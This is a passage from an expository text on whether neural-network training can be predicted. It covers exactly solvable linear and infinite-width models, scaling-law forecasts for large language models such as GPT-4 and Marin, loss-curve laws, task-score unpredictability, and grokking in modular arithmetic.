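Real data are rarely white, though developers can whiten them beforehand. Alignment of the starting weights is a stronger condition, because aligning them exactly requires knowing the components of C in advance. With random starting weights, the components compete for the same hidden units. Saxe and colleagues simulated this case with 32 uncorrelated inputs, each paired with a list of 1,000 features, and a starting strength of one millionth. Competition delayed learning, but the formula remained a reasonable approximation. It predicts how strongly the network has learned each component, which is an aggregate quantity, but no longer gives the individual weights.

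The condition p = q also matters. *Dynamical coarse-graining of neural-network training* (2026) gives an example with a target of 2. The weights (1, 1) and (2, ½) both produce an output of 1, but the output rises at a rate of 2 in the first case and 4.25 in the second. The output alone is therefore not enough to predict how it will change next. Adding the sum of squares p² + q² is enough, because the output and this sum together determine how both will change. Israeli and Goldenfeld likewise required that a summary of merged cells contain everything needed to compute its own future.

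Depth changes the shape of the curve. For L layers of weights with equal starting values, Saxe and colleagues obtained

da/dt = L a^(2 − 2/L) (s − a).

With one layer, learning follows the exponential approach of the one-weight example, and with two layers it follows the formula above. With four layers, s = 1 and a₀ = 0.001, half-learning takes about 15.5 units of time, compared with 3.45 for two layers. This comparison is not quite fair because the best step size also depends on depth. When Saxe and colleagues tuned the step size separately for linear networks of 3 to 100 layers, the number of steps needed to learn handwritten digits levelled off as depth increased.

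They also compared the formula with a network whose hidden units apply tanh. The network's learning curves were similar to the formula's, but they expected the similarity to depend on the task. With small weights, tanh is almost a straight line, so the formula can describe the early phase of training. It should become inaccurate once the weights are large enough that tanh is no longer nearly straight.

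### The infinite-width limit

Another way to get a formula is to keep the non-linear functions and make the layers extremely wide. Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018) proved in *Neural Tangent Kernel* that, as width goes to infinity, a network trained with vanishingly small steps behaves as a linear model in its weights. The linearised networks described earlier become exact in this limit.

The proof concerns a table of numbers, the neural tangent kernel. For two inputs x and x′, it is

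K(x, x′) = Σ (∂f(x)/∂w)(∂f(x′)/∂w),

where f is the network's output and the sum runs over all weights w. The kernel measures how much a step that corrects the output for x′ also moves the output for x. In a finite network, it depends on the random start and changes during training. Jacot and colleagues showed that in the limit it is the same for every start and stays constant.

If a layer has N neurons and each contributes about 1/√N to the output, changing every weight by about 1/√N in a helpful direction changes the output by about N × 1/√N × 1/√N = 1. With a million neurons, each weight therefore needs to move by only about a thousandth. The slopes hardly change over so short a distance, so the kernel hardly changes either.

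With squared error, the outputs on the training examples then follow

f(t) = y + e^(−Kt)(f(0) − y),

where y is the list of correct answers and K, up to a constant factor, is the table of kernel values for all pairs of examples. The matrix exponential plays the same role as the factor (1 − rh)^t in the one-weight example. Suppose, as a made-up case, that there are two examples, with kernel values of 2 for each with itself and 1 between them. The average of the two errors shrinks as e^(−3t) and their difference as e^(−t). At t = 1, about 5% of the average and 37% of the difference remain.

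The limit removes much of what makes networks useful. *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory* (2021) points out that the hidden layers respond to any input just as they did at their random start. Training only changes how the network combines these random features, so a hidden neuron that detects nothing useful at first never learns to. Jacot and colleagues noted that the hidden layers do contribute to learning, but through the combined effect of changes too small to see in any one neuron.

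Forecasts based on the limit can therefore overestimate how many examples a network needs. If the correct answer depends on only a few directions in the input, a network that adapts its features can find them and learn from fewer examples than a fixed kernel. Pre-trained networks tend to stay closer to the linear approximation, and recent evidence suggests that this includes lightly fine-tuned language models.

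### Limits in which features change

Whether a network's features change during training depends partly on the number that multiplies its output. If that number is small, the weights have to move further to produce the same answer. In an experiment by Chizat and colleagues, a network with 200 hidden neurons learned to imitate one with three. With a multiplier of 0.1, its weights grew and gathered around the directions used by the three neurons. With a multiplier of 30, the loss also fell, but the weights barely moved. Researchers call the first kind of training rich and the second lazy.

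*Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks* (2020) describes a limit in which networks of any depth remain rich. Bordelon and Pehlevan (2022), in *Self-Consistent Dynamical Field Theory of Kernel Evolution in Wide Neural Networks*, derived equations that cover both kinds of training, with a number γ₀ that sets the strength of feature learning. For a two-layer linear network with whitened data, the overall error Δ follows a single equation:

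dΔ/dt = −2√(1 + γ₀²(y − Δ)²) Δ,

where y is the size of the target. At γ₀ = 0, the square root is 1 and the error shrinks exponentially, as in the kernel limit. For very large γ₀, the equation becomes that of Saxe and colleagues, with y in place of s and time running γ₀ times as fast. The two formulas are therefore opposite ends of one family.

For non-linear networks, the method of solution is much longer. The unknowns are kernels that compare the hidden layers' responses to every pair of examples at every pair of times. A computer finds them as follows:

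1. It starts with a guess for all the kernels.
2. It uses them to calculate the network's outputs over the whole of training.
3. It draws random sample neurons and calculates how each one would change over the same period.
4. It averages over these neurons to get new kernels, then repeats the procedure until the kernels stop changing.

For a network with three hidden layers, this took about 15 rounds. In a test on ten images, the predictions matched real networks almost perfectly at widths of about 500 and above. Approximations that kept the kernel fixed, or corrected it only slightly, failed when feature learning was strong.

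Calculating the course of learning seldom takes less computation than simulating it. Bordelon and Pehlevan compared how the computation required grows with the number of examples P, the number of time steps T and the width N. The last column ignores constant factors and sets P, T and N to 1,000.

| Method | Growth of the work | Operations |
|---|---|---|
| Training the network | PN²T | 10^12 |
| Fixed kernel, final outputs | P³ | 10^9 |
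| Equations for changing features | P³T³ | 10^18 |

Solving the equations for changing features takes less computation than training only if the width far exceeds P times T, which here means far more than a million neurons per layer. The fixed kernel can also take more computation than training. With a million examples and the same width and number of steps, it needs about 10^18 operations, compared with about 10^15 for training.

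An earlier exact procedure requires even more computation. *Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks* explains that the amount can grow exponentially with the number of training steps, because each step nests another layer of non-linear functions inside the averages. Linear networks with one hidden layer are the easiest case, and deep networks with non-polynomial units such as tanh are the hardest.

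These equations rarely save computation, but they do show that the kernels and the loss of a sufficiently wide network barely depend on the random seed, or on the width if γ₀ is fixed. In line with this, Bordelon and Pehlevan found that the losses of image classifiers with 250 and 500 channels followed almost the same course. Training the narrower network takes about a quarter of the computation per step, so predicting the wider one this way takes less computation than solving the equations.

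### Newer solvable models

Recent work has extended exact solutions to more kinds of network, usually by finding conditions under which a few numbers determine their own future. *Neural Quadratic Forms* (2026) studies models whose output is quadratic in the weights but can depend on the input in a non-linear way. Under suitable conditions on the data and the start, each component follows

z(t) = γz₀ / (κz₀ + (γ − κz₀)e^(−2γt)),

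where γ and κ are constants calculated from the data. With γ = s and κ = 1, this is the formula for the two-layer linear network. The conditions again require the starting weights to be aligned with the components.

ReLU networks are linear as long as each hidden neuron stays on or off for each example. *Make Haste Slowly* (2025) uses this property to calculate their training from linear modules. *Dynamical coarse-graining of neural-network training* groups neurons that are on for the same examples and obtains an exact reduced description, which it applies to a network with 240 hidden neurons. The grouping holds until a neuron switches on or off for some example. A forecaster then has to regroup the neurons, so the method may save little work over simulation in a long run with many switches.

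Other solutions concern networks that process sequences. *A theory of noisy linear recurrent neural network learning dynamics* (2026) analyses a network that feeds its hidden state back into itself. If the weights start in suitably aligned directions, gradient descent never changes those directions, so equations for a few scalars can replace those for whole matrices. *Theory of learning of high-dimensional controlled non-linear dynamical systems (I)* (2026) defines a class of solvable models in which the signal changes continuously instead of passing through separate layers. It covers only training in which every example is new, which leaves out memorisation.

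Language models are further from the solvable cases. *Geometry of Semantics in Next-Token Prediction* (2025) studies a simplified model that predicts the next word. The model learns components one after another with squared error, as in the work of Saxe and colleagues, but learns them all at once with a weighted version of that loss. The order of learning therefore depends on the loss as well as the data. Language models typically use cross-entropy loss, and the closed formula doesn't apply to it.

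*High-Dimensional Learning Dynamics of Attention-Indexed Models* (2026) considers simplified versions of attention, the mechanism by which a transformer combines information from different positions in a text. The rate of change of an average depends on second-order statistics, which depend on third-order ones, and so on without end. In general, no finite set of these statistics is enough to calculate its own later values, although one special case has a complete solution. Cutting off the series gives formulas that are polynomials in time. If the true statistics stay bounded, these formulas can be accurate only for a limited time, because polynomials eventually grow without limit.

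### The case for "learning mechanics"

Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, argue that results like these are the beginnings of a general theory, which they call learning mechanics. They offer five lines of evidence:

1. Some simplified settings have exact solutions, including deep linear networks and linearised ones.
2. Limits such as infinite width make complicated networks simpler to describe.
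3. Simple empirical laws relate summary quantities, as scaling laws do for the loss.
4. Researchers can separate the effects of training settings. With the right scaling rules, for example, the best step size for a narrow network is also nearly the best for a wide one.
5. Different systems behave alike. Image generators with different designs can produce almost identical pictures from the same random noise.

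The third line includes a forecast that requires only a division. In the one-weight example, training diverges if the curvature h exceeds 2/r, where r is the step size. When researchers train an ordinary network on all its data at every step, the largest curvature typically rises to about 2/r and stays there. With a step size of 0.01, we can therefore expect a curvature of about 200 late in training. Once the curvature passes the threshold, the weights begin to oscillate, which pushes them towards regions of lower curvature. No one has yet explained the initial rise quantitatively in realistic networks, so the rule doesn't predict when the curvature will reach 2/r.

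Another kind of forecast uses quantities such as p² − q², which stay constant during training if the steps are vanishingly small, so their values late in training are known from the start. Similar quantities exist for ReLU networks and for parts of transformers, because certain changes to the weights leave the output unchanged. Real training takes larger steps, so these quantities change slowly.

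Simon and colleagues want to predict averages accurately in typical cases, rather than predict every weight or give guarantees for the worst case. They consider a theory that tracks individual parameters in practical systems "all but hopeless", and compare a complete description to a map as large as the world. They expect their own theory to fail for many small or handcrafted systems. A proof that exact weights are irreducible would therefore not refute their programme, and Chatziafratis and colleagues' handcrafted support vector machine does not refute it either.

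### Objections and replies

One objection is that capable researchers have looked for a theory for decades without finding one. Simon and colleagues reply that successful deep networks are recent, that experiments on them are quick, and that other sciences also took decades to develop. These points make the failure to find a theory less discouraging, but they don't show that one exists.

Sceptics also point out that solvable models are very primitive compared with large language models. Simon and colleagues agree that extending the theory to language models will take considerable time, but argue that partial theories are already useful. Their best example is that developers can tune the step size on a narrow network and transfer it to a wide one, instead of tuning the large network directly. They acknowledge that the underlying theory does not fully explain why this works so well, since it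 describes networks of infinite width, while the width of a real network is far smaller than the size of its data set.

A third objection is that what matters is a model's high-level behaviour, such as its abilities and goals. In reply, they compare learning mechanics to physics, research into the internal mechanisms of trained networks to biology, and the study of behaviour to psychology, and say that all three would be necessary. They in effect concede that a successful theory of training might predict the loss without predicting what a model will do in a given situation.

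Others think the missing piece is a theory of data. Simon and colleagues answer that such a theory is needed but is not enough by itself, and they list the structure of natural data among their open problems. The lack of a theory of data limits even the solvable models. Saxe and colleagues' formula takes the strengths s from the training data, so it can't be used to forecast learning on data that have not yet been collected unless a theory supplies those strengths.

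The last objection is that AI systems will understand themselves before people understand them. Simon and colleagues think it more likely that human experts and AI will make the main advances together. They add that a theory people can follow would help people oversee AI systems. That benefit is a reason to want the theory, but it has no bearing on whether training is predictable.

The five objections do not include computational irreducibility. The programme assumes that the summaries people care about are regular enough to predict, and its evidence consists of cases where they are. Simon and colleagues warn that most summary quantities do not seem to obey any simple law, so successfully forecasting one is weak evidence that another can be forecast.

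They also state a more specific assumption, the Discretization Hypothesis, that practical networks approximate infinitely large ones, much as a weather model on a grid approximates continuous air. No one has proved the hypothesis or even made it precise, but they say it would be refuted if finite size had a general benefit that no infinite network could provide. Even if the hypothesis is true, making predictions from it would still require solving the infinite network's equations, which can take far more computation than training when the network learns features.

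Simon and colleagues acknowledge that no unified model of deep, non-linear learning exists. Deep linear networks are non-linear in their weights but can represent only linear functions of the data, while kernel models can represent non-linear functions but are linear in their weights. Practical networks are non-linear in both respects, and each solvable model that is also non-linear in both captures only part of what they do. Simon and colleagues hope for a solution within a decade. For now, they write, practitioners make little use of theory in their daily work, and no theory provides a reliable way to calculate the exponents of scaling laws from the data and the network's design.

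## The loss of a large language model forecast from small runs

Developers of large language models measure the exponents of scaling laws on small models, because no theory yet predicts them. A language model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text. Its loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that came next. If p were always 1/10, the loss would be ln 10, or about 2.30.

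Computation is usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOPs), each a single addition or multiplication. Training a model with N parameters (the weights and similar adjustable numbers) on D tokens of data takes about 6ND FLOPs.

### Fitting a curve with a floor

The most widely used scaling law is

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β.

The constant E is the floor, the loss that would remain with unlimited size and data because text is partly unpredictable. For a given amount of compute C, some split between size and data gives the lowest loss. Along these best splits the law simplifies to

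L(C) = E + aC^(−b), with b = αβ/(α + β).

If α and β are both 0.3, b is 0.15, and ten times as much compute removes about 29% of the loss above the floor. A forecast then takes four steps:

1. Fix a recipe, meaning the network's design, the mixture of data and the rules for adjusting the training settings as the model grows.
2. Train small models with several amounts of compute, and find the lowest loss for each amount.
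3. Fit E, a and b to these losses.
4. Put the large run's compute into the formula.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that three small runs use 1, 10 and 100 units of compute and reach losses of 3.800, 3.216 and 2.802. The curve 1.8 + 2C^(−0.15), where C is compute, passes through all three points. For a run of 100,000 units, a thousand times the largest small run, it gives a loss of 2.156.

Now suppose that the middle run had reached 3.206 instead, a difference of 0.3%. The curve through the three points becomes 1.943 + 1.857C^(−0.167). The exponent has changed by only 0.017, but the two forecasts drift apart:

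| Compute | First curve | Second curve | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2.510 | 2.527 | 0.02 |
| 100,000 | 2.156 | 2.213 | 0.06 |
| 100,000,000 | 1.926 | 2.028 | 0.10 |

If the floor were known exactly, an exponent too small by 0.01 would overstate the loss above the floor by 2% at ten times the compute of the largest small run, 7% at a thousand times and 15% at a million times. But the loss above the floor shrinks as compute grows, so very long extrapolations depend mostly on the floor, and the losses of small runs never get close to it.

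Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, found the same weakness in real models. They fitted several independent curves, each to 128 runs of models with 4 to 34 million parameters. The curves agreed near the data but diverged further out because their estimates of the floor varied greatly. Assumptions about the floor can also change which design looks better for larger models. The researchers compared two places to put a transformer's normalisation layers, which rescale the values passing through the network, and one design was better at the sizes they tested. In the extrapolated curves, the other design eventually overtook it if each curve had its own floor, but not if they shared one.

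Expressing errors as percentages of the loss also makes forecasts look more accurate than they are, because the loss includes the floor. On the first invented curve, a loss 1% higher than forecast for 100,000 units corresponds to about a third less compute, and a loss 0.2% higher corresponds to 8% less.

### OpenAI's forecast for GPT-4

The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes a forecast of this kind for GPT-4, then OpenAI's largest model. OpenAI fitted a power law with a floor to the losses of models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. It used the fit to predict GPT-4's final loss on OpenAI's own computer code, which was not in the training data. OpenAI made the forecast shortly after the run began, without using any partial results from it, and reported that the forecast was highly accurate. But it did not publish the size of the error or GPT-4's size and compute,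 so outsiders could judge the forecast only from a graph.

OpenAI also forecast GPT-4's score on HumanEval, a set of problems solved by writing short Python functions. The forecast came from smaller models that used at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute. For a group of problems, the average of −log(pass rate) was approximately αC^(−k). On a logarithmic scale, an improvement from 1% to 2% is as large as one from 40% to 80%, so slow early progress is visible.

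OpenAI left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by how well smaller models did on them. It registered its predictions before training ended. The predictions were very accurate for the third-easiest group and almost as accurate for most of the others, but GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group. The method only works on problems that small models solve at least occasionally, since a pass rate of zero has no logarithm, so it can't forecast when a model will first solve a problem that no smaller model has solved.

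Another task, Hindsight Neglect, asks whether a bet was a good decision when its result went against the odds. Larger models in an earlier series had done worse on it than smaller ones. Extending that trend would have predicted an even lower score for GPT-4, but GPT-4 did much better.

### Forecasts published before the result

If developers publish a forecast only after a run, readers can't tell how many other forecasts failed or whether the developers adjusted the fit. Marin, an open project that began at Stanford University, avoids this problem by publishing its forecasts beforehand. According to Marin's model card *delphi-3e20-6.7Bparams-7Btokens*, the project predicted the final loss of a model with 25 billion parameters and 600 billion training tokens to within 0.2%. The runs used to make the forecast took 300 times less compute than the large run.

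The project then switched to a mixture-of-experts design, in which each token uses only some of the model's parameters. *Marin 535B-A23B launch note* (Hall, 2026) reports that the loss of a model with 129 billion parameters, 16 billion of them active for each token, came within 1% of its published forecast. Judging by the invented curve, an error of that size in loss could still mean a considerable error in compute.

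Marin's largest run trains a model with 535 billion parameters, 23 billion of them active, on 18 trillion tokens. Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026) announced a public forecast of the model's score on Paloma, a benchmark that measures how well a model predicts many kinds of text. The Chinese outlet Huxiu described the preparations in *斯坦福大学启动Marin项目，训练5350亿参数大模型并全程公开训练过程* (2026). The team first trained four models with 1.6 to 27.7 billion parameters, using about 1% of the compute planned for the large run. The small runs also revealed a fault, abnormally large gradients, so the team added a penalty to keep training stable.

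About two weeks into the run, Hall wrote that the loss was in line with the predictions. Pretraining finished on 5 November 2026, according to *Architecture Decisions for Marin 535B-A23B* (Dial, 2026). During the run, the team changed the data mixture and twice increased the length of text the model processes at once. A curve that relates loss only to compute doesn't account for such changes, so a fair test of the forecast has to consider whether the small runs included them too.

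A forecast of the final loss assumes that training stays stable, but trial runs don't always reveal instability. In an earlier Marin run, a model with 32 billion parameters had many more sudden spikes in its loss than the team had seen before, even though trial runs with 22 and 70 billion parameters had been "buttery smooth". The team eventually had to change the network in the middle of the run, adding a step that rescales the vectors its attention mechanism compares.

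### Forecasting the whole curve

The step size, or learning rate, usually rises during a short warm-up and then falls for the rest of the run. A law fitted to final losses doesn't describe the loss halfway through, because the step size is still large then. *A Multi-Power Law for Loss Curve Prediction Across Learning Rate Schedules* (Luo, Wen and colleagues, 2025) presents a formula that uses the planned step sizes to predict the loss at every step after the warm-up.

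They started from the observation that two runs reach similar losses when their step sizes add up to the same total. This is what one would expect if training is nearly continuous, since the total is then the elapsed time. But the run whose step size has fallen further has a somewhat lower loss. The formula adds a correction for this:

L(t) = L₀ + A·S(t)^(−α) − B Σ (r_(k−1) − r_k) G_k(t)

G_k(t) = 1 − (C·r_k^(−γ)·S_k(t) + 1)^(−β)

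Here r_k is the step size at step k, S(t) is the sum of all step sizes up to step t, including the warm-up, and S_k(t) is the sum from step k to step t. Each reduction in step size lowers the loss in proportion to the size of the reduction. This decrease happens gradually, because G_k starts near 0 and rises towards 1.

Luo and colleagues fitted the formula's seven constants separately for models with 25, 100 and 400 million parameters. For each size they used three runs, two of 24,000 steps and one of 16,000. They then predicted the loss curves of runs with schedules not used in fitting, and of runs lasting 72,000 steps. The average error was between 0.0038 and 0.0053.

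The three runs together take 64,000 steps, so using them to forecast a single run of 72,000 steps saves little computation. The formula saves more when it is reused for many schedules. Luo and colleagues used it to search for the schedule with the lowest predicted loss, and the one they found beat the commonly used cosine schedule in a real run. But the formula has no term for model size, so constants fitted to a small model don't predict the loss of a large one.

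They also showed how such a law could arise from a process much like the one-weight example. Suppose that the loss is quadratic and has many independent directions, each with its own curvature h. The loss in each direction falls exponentially, roughly as e^(−2hS). The steep directions disappear first, leaving flatter ones that improve more slowly, so the total falls more slowly than any single exponential. If the number of directions with curvature h is proportional to h^(−ν), and their average squared distance from the best weights is proportional to h^(−κ), the part of the loss that doesn't come from noise falls as S^(−α), with

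α = 2 − ν − κ.

With ν = 0.5 and κ = 1, for example, α is 0.5, and this part of the loss halves whenever S quadruples. In this model, one can calculate the exponent before training, but only from the distribution of curvatures and starting distances. In a real network, the curvatures also change during training, and the largest one tends to settle near 2/r. Luo and colleagues suspect this is why their fitted correction depends on the current step size in a way the quadratic model doesn't reproduce.

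Loss curves for models of different sizes can have the same shape. *Scaling Collapse Reveals Universal Dynamics in Compute-Optimally Trained Neural Networks* (2025) compares models that each use the best split of compute between size and data. When the curves are rescaled so that every run ends at a compute of 1 and a loss of 1, they almost coincide. If the step size falls during training, the differences between sizes are smaller than the variation between random seeds at a single size.

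The scaling law for size and data helps explain this. At the best split between size and data, the ratio of the size term to the data term in the loss above the floor is the same for every model size. If α and β are both 0.3, the two terms are equal. After a fraction x of the data, the loss above the floor is then (1 + x^(−0.3))/2 times its final value, whatever the model's size, or about 1.5 times after a tenth of the data. This calculation ignores changes in step size, which the paper covers with a separate model of noise. The match breaks down when developers scale the training settings badly, so a large run that leaves the shared curve gives an early warning of bad scaling.

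Developers can also forecast a model's final loss from the early part of its own training run. *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling Law Estimation* (2024) finds that about the first third of training is generally enough. This saves at most two-thirds of the run, far less than forecasting from small models does, but the data come from the model being predicted.

### Why settings carry over to larger models

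All of these forecasts require well-chosen training settings (hyperparameters). Poor settings raise a model's loss, and if small models are tuned worse than larger ones, the fitted curve is too steep. Lourie, Cho and colleagues tested how much tuning is needed by trying random settings at each model size. With 4 or 16 attempts per size, they couldn't recover a reliable law. With 64, the law was visible but extrapolated poorly, and with 256 it was accurate.

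Poor tuning has misled the field before. Lourie, Cho and colleagues recount that an influential study in 2020 recommended increasing model size much faster than data, so developers trained several early language models on too little text. A study in 2022 found that size and data should grow at the same rate. Later work attributed the disagreement partly to tuning and partly to differences in warm-up and parameter counting.

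Trying 256 settings is practical only for small models. If training data grow in proportion to model size, one run with a billion parameters takes as much compute as 65,536 runs with 4 million. Developers therefore need to know how the best settings change with size.

The same kind of arithmetic as in the infinite-width limit partly explains how the step size should change with width. A neuron in a layer of width N adds up N inputs, so if every weight moves by δ in a helpful direction, the sum changes by about Nδ. Adam, a common variant of gradient descent, moves each weight by roughly the step size, however steep the slope. A step size that suits a narrow network is therefore too large for a wide one, and making the step size inversely proportional to width corrects this. For example, a step size of 0.01 at width 256 becomes about 0.0003 at width 8,192. The rules for transferring step sizes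 between widths build on this idea.

Large models are also less sensitive to their settings. In the random searches by Lourie and colleagues, 7.9% of the settings came within 0.1 bits per character of the best result at 4 million parameters, and 28.1% did at 134 million. A model has many settings, but the number of independent directions in which the loss was sensitive to them fell to about one as models grew. An imperfect rule for choosing settings may therefore be good enough. Lourie and colleagues caution that the reduced sensitivity could depend on how the settings are scaled, and one of their two transformer designs became only slightly easier to tune with size.

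Other rules come from fitting, like the scaling laws themselves. For the 535-billion-parameter model, Dial gives a step size proportional to

D^(−0.3461) × width^(−0.3448) × √(tokens per step).

The step size should fall by more than half when the number of training tokens grows tenfold, and by about a fifth when the width doubles. This dependence on width is weaker than the one calculated for Adam, but the two are consistent because Marin's optimiser keeps the overall size of most weight matrices fixed. A rule may therefore have to be measured again when the training method changes.

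### Why task scores are harder to forecast

People usually want to know what a model will be able to do, and its loss is only indirectly related to that. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study to check whether scores followed a smooth curve of the form y = a·e^(cx) + b, where y is the score and x is the loss on a chosen set of texts. They did on 18 tasks (39%). On the other 28, scores fell as models improved, rose and fell, fluctuated widely, showed no trend, or stayed flat and then suddenly climbed. These patterns are differences between models, not changes within a single training run.

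Some of this irregularity comes from scoring each answer as either right or wrong. Suppose an answer has 20 tokens, all of which must be correct, and the model gets each one right independently with the same probability. At 80% per token, the whole answer is right 1% of the time. At 90% this rises to 12%, at 95% to 36% and at 99% to 82%. Steady improvement in the probability per token therefore leaves the score near zero at first and then raises it steeply.

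Multiple-choice scores are also hard to forecast because they depend on the probabilities a model gives to wrong answers, according to *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024). If the right answer's probability rises from 2% to 5% while a wrong answer's rises from 1% to 6%, the model now chooses the wrong answer even though it gives the right one a higher probability than before. To forecast the score, one has to predict how both probabilities change.

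To deal with this, Marin first predicts a smooth quantity, such as the log-probability of each answer, and then uses results from other models to convert it into a score. Marin reports that accuracy stays near chance below about 10^21 FLOPs, while the probabilities improve smoothly. Progress is therefore visible before the score improves, but the conversion requires results from other models that have already passed the threshold.

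The data used to measure the loss also matter. Lourie, Hu and Cho compared models trained on C4 and RedPajama, two collections of web text. On CoQA, a question-answering task, the RedPajama models seemed to improve sooner when the loss was measured on C4, but the C4 models seemed to improve sooner when it was measured on computer code. Differences in test format and network design can also matter. CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test, showed a rise and fall in one study and a clean trend in another. One result seemed to show no trend because the models' losses covered too small a range. The 39% figure therefore describes particular models and methods, and better measurement might raise it.

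Loss can sometimes be forecast even when the training data changes. *Loss-to-Loss Prediction* finds simple power-law relationships between the losses of models trained on different data, which held at up to 20 times the compute used to fit them. An average loss can still hide differences between subjects. *Relative Scaling Laws for LLMs* (2025) finds that more compute improves performance overall but affects areas of knowledge unevenly.

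Models trained on the same data tend to have similar abilities if their losses are equal, even when their designs differ. Developers can therefore use the loss to compare designs without predicting any abilities. They can also predict one model's scores from those of another with the same loss, but only if a model has already reached that loss.

OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* reports that the loss on OpenAI's main evaluation data was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, and has since fallen below 0.8. Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, writes that nobody could tell in advance that major abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics would appear at these levels. Zvi Mowshowitz adds in a commentary, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, that the measure covers only pretraining, the first and longest stage of training on text. GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 differ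 little on it, although almost three years separate them. Even a perfect forecast of the pretraining loss would have missed most of what OpenAI gained from later stages of training during that time.

### Is this prediction without simulation?

Marin's forecast for its 25-billion-parameter model counts as a shortcut because the small runs took far less computation than the large one. The shortcut for rule 90 follows from the rule itself, but a developer can't calculate the loss from a recipe without completed runs. Like other aggregate forecasts, Marin's doesn't show whether anyone could predict the exact weights.

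The saving is smaller over a whole project than for a single run. Lourie, Cho and colleagues note that most of the cost of developing language models comes from experiments rather than final training runs. Developers run many of these experiments to find a good recipe, and one thing they look for is predictability. OpenAI said that methods that behave predictably across sizes were a large focus of the GPT-4 project. The successful forecasts therefore come from recipes that people chose partly because they scale smoothly, so they don't show that an arbitrary learning system would be as easy to predict.

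Simon and colleagues compare scaling laws to Kepler's laws of planetary motion, which were also fitted to observations. Astronomers used Kepler's laws for decades before Newton derived them from a deeper theory. Without a derivation, developers can check a scaling law only at sizes they have already trained, and can't calculate where it will stop holding. The standard formula is known to fail when the amount of data, D, is very small. Its term B/D^β grows without limit as D approaches zero, but a model that gives equal probability to each of the 128,256 tokens in the vocabulary of Marin's smaller models has a loss of only about 11.8.

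## A network that generalises long after it has memorised

A fitted curve can forecast a loss only if the loss keeps changing in a regular way. In some small networks, the error on new examples stays almost constant for most of the run and then falls suddenly. *Grokking* (Power, Burda and colleagues, 2022) first reported this late generalisation and named it. Grokking has since become a standard test of whether anyone can predict a sudden change in a learning system.

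### Perfect on the training examples, poor on the rest

In their best-known run, Power and colleagues trained a small transformer, with about 400,000 parameters, on division modulo 97. Only the remainder after dividing by 97 counts, so 1 divided by 2 is 49, because 2 × 49 = 98, which leaves a remainder of 1. They trained the network on half of the 97 × 96 = 9,312 possible divisions and tested it on the other half. The network received each number as an arbitrary symbol, so nothing in the input showed that 5 comes after 4.

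Training accuracy was almost perfect within 1,000 steps. Test accuracy barely improved until step 100,000 and took nearly 1,000,000 steps to become almost perfect. Anyone who stopped the run at step 10,000 would have concluded that the network could only memorise.

The delay grows fairly regularly as the amount of training data falls. In another task, which combined rearrangements of five objects, networks trained on about 25 to 30% of the table had a median time to generalise that rose by 40 to 50% for each percentage point of data removed. Removing five points therefore multiplies the median time by roughly 5 to 8. Short runs with more data can thus forecast the median time over seeds for long runs with less, but only if the network generalises at all, and a flat test curve does not show whether it eventually will. On the table for x³ + xy² + y, networks had not generalised after 100,000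 steps even with 95% of the data.

### The method inside the network

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out what such a network learns. They trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers modulo 113, using 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. Every step used all the training pairs and shrank each weight slightly, a technique called weight decay. The network soon memorised its training pairs but generalised only after about 10,000 steps.

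The finished network adds a and b as follows:

1. It converts a into cos(wa) and sin(wa), and b into cos(wb) and sin(wb), where w = 2πk/113 for some whole number k. This places each number on a circle, like an hour on a clock face.
2. It combines these values to get cos(w(a + b)) and sin(w(a + b)). For example, cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb).
3. For every possible answer c, it calculates cos(w(a + b − c)), which equals 1 if c is correct.
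4. It adds up these values for five different k, called the key frequencies, and chooses the c with the highest total.

The fourth step is necessary because a single frequency barely separates some wrong answers from the correct one. The sum 70 + 60 is 130, which leaves a remainder of 17. With k = 14 alone, the correct answer scores 1, but the wrong answer 25 scores 0.998. The network used k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five count equally, 17 scores 5 and 25 scores about 1.4.

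Nanda and colleagues tested this account by changing the network's outputs. The loss rose significantly when they removed any one of the key frequencies, and fell by 70% when they removed everything except the key frequencies.

### Three stages behind a flat curve

The same kind of test can measure progress during training. Restricted loss is the loss when the outputs keep only the key frequencies, so it falls as the trigonometric method improves. Excluded loss is the loss on the training pairs after those frequencies are removed from the outputs. It is low while the network relies on memorised answers and rises as the network comes to rely on the trigonometric method.

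| Stage | Steps | Test loss | Restricted loss | Excluded loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0 to 1,400 | High | High | Falls |
| Circuit formation | 1,400 to 9,400 | Flat | Starts to fall | Rises |
| Cleanup | 9,400 to 14,000 | Drops suddenly | Keeps falling | Levels off |

A circuit is a part of a network that performs a particular computation. The circuit for the trigonometric method forms over about 8,000 steps, during which the training and test losses hardly move. The test loss drops only when weight decay removes the memorised answers, which require larger weights than the trigonometric method. With Nanda and colleagues' settings, weight decay multiplies each weight by 0.999 per step, so a weight halves in about 693 steps once the gradient no longer maintains it.

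A made-up example shows how such gradual changes can produce a sudden rise in accuracy. Suppose the circuit adds a fixed amount to the correct answer's score, and the memorised part adds random noise to the scores of all 113 answers. If the fixed amount is half the standard deviation of the noise, the correct answer scores highest in about 3% of cases. This rises to 8% at one standard deviation, 31% at two and 91% at four. If the noise halves every 693 steps, accuracy climbs from 8% to 91% in about 1,400 steps.

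### Measures that require a finished run

Nanda and colleagues took the key frequencies from the finished network and looked for them in earlier versions. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), researchers typically derive progress measures this way. Someone at step 5,000 of training on a new kind of task would not know what to measure. Nanda and colleagues acknowledge that they have no general way to predict when the jump will come.

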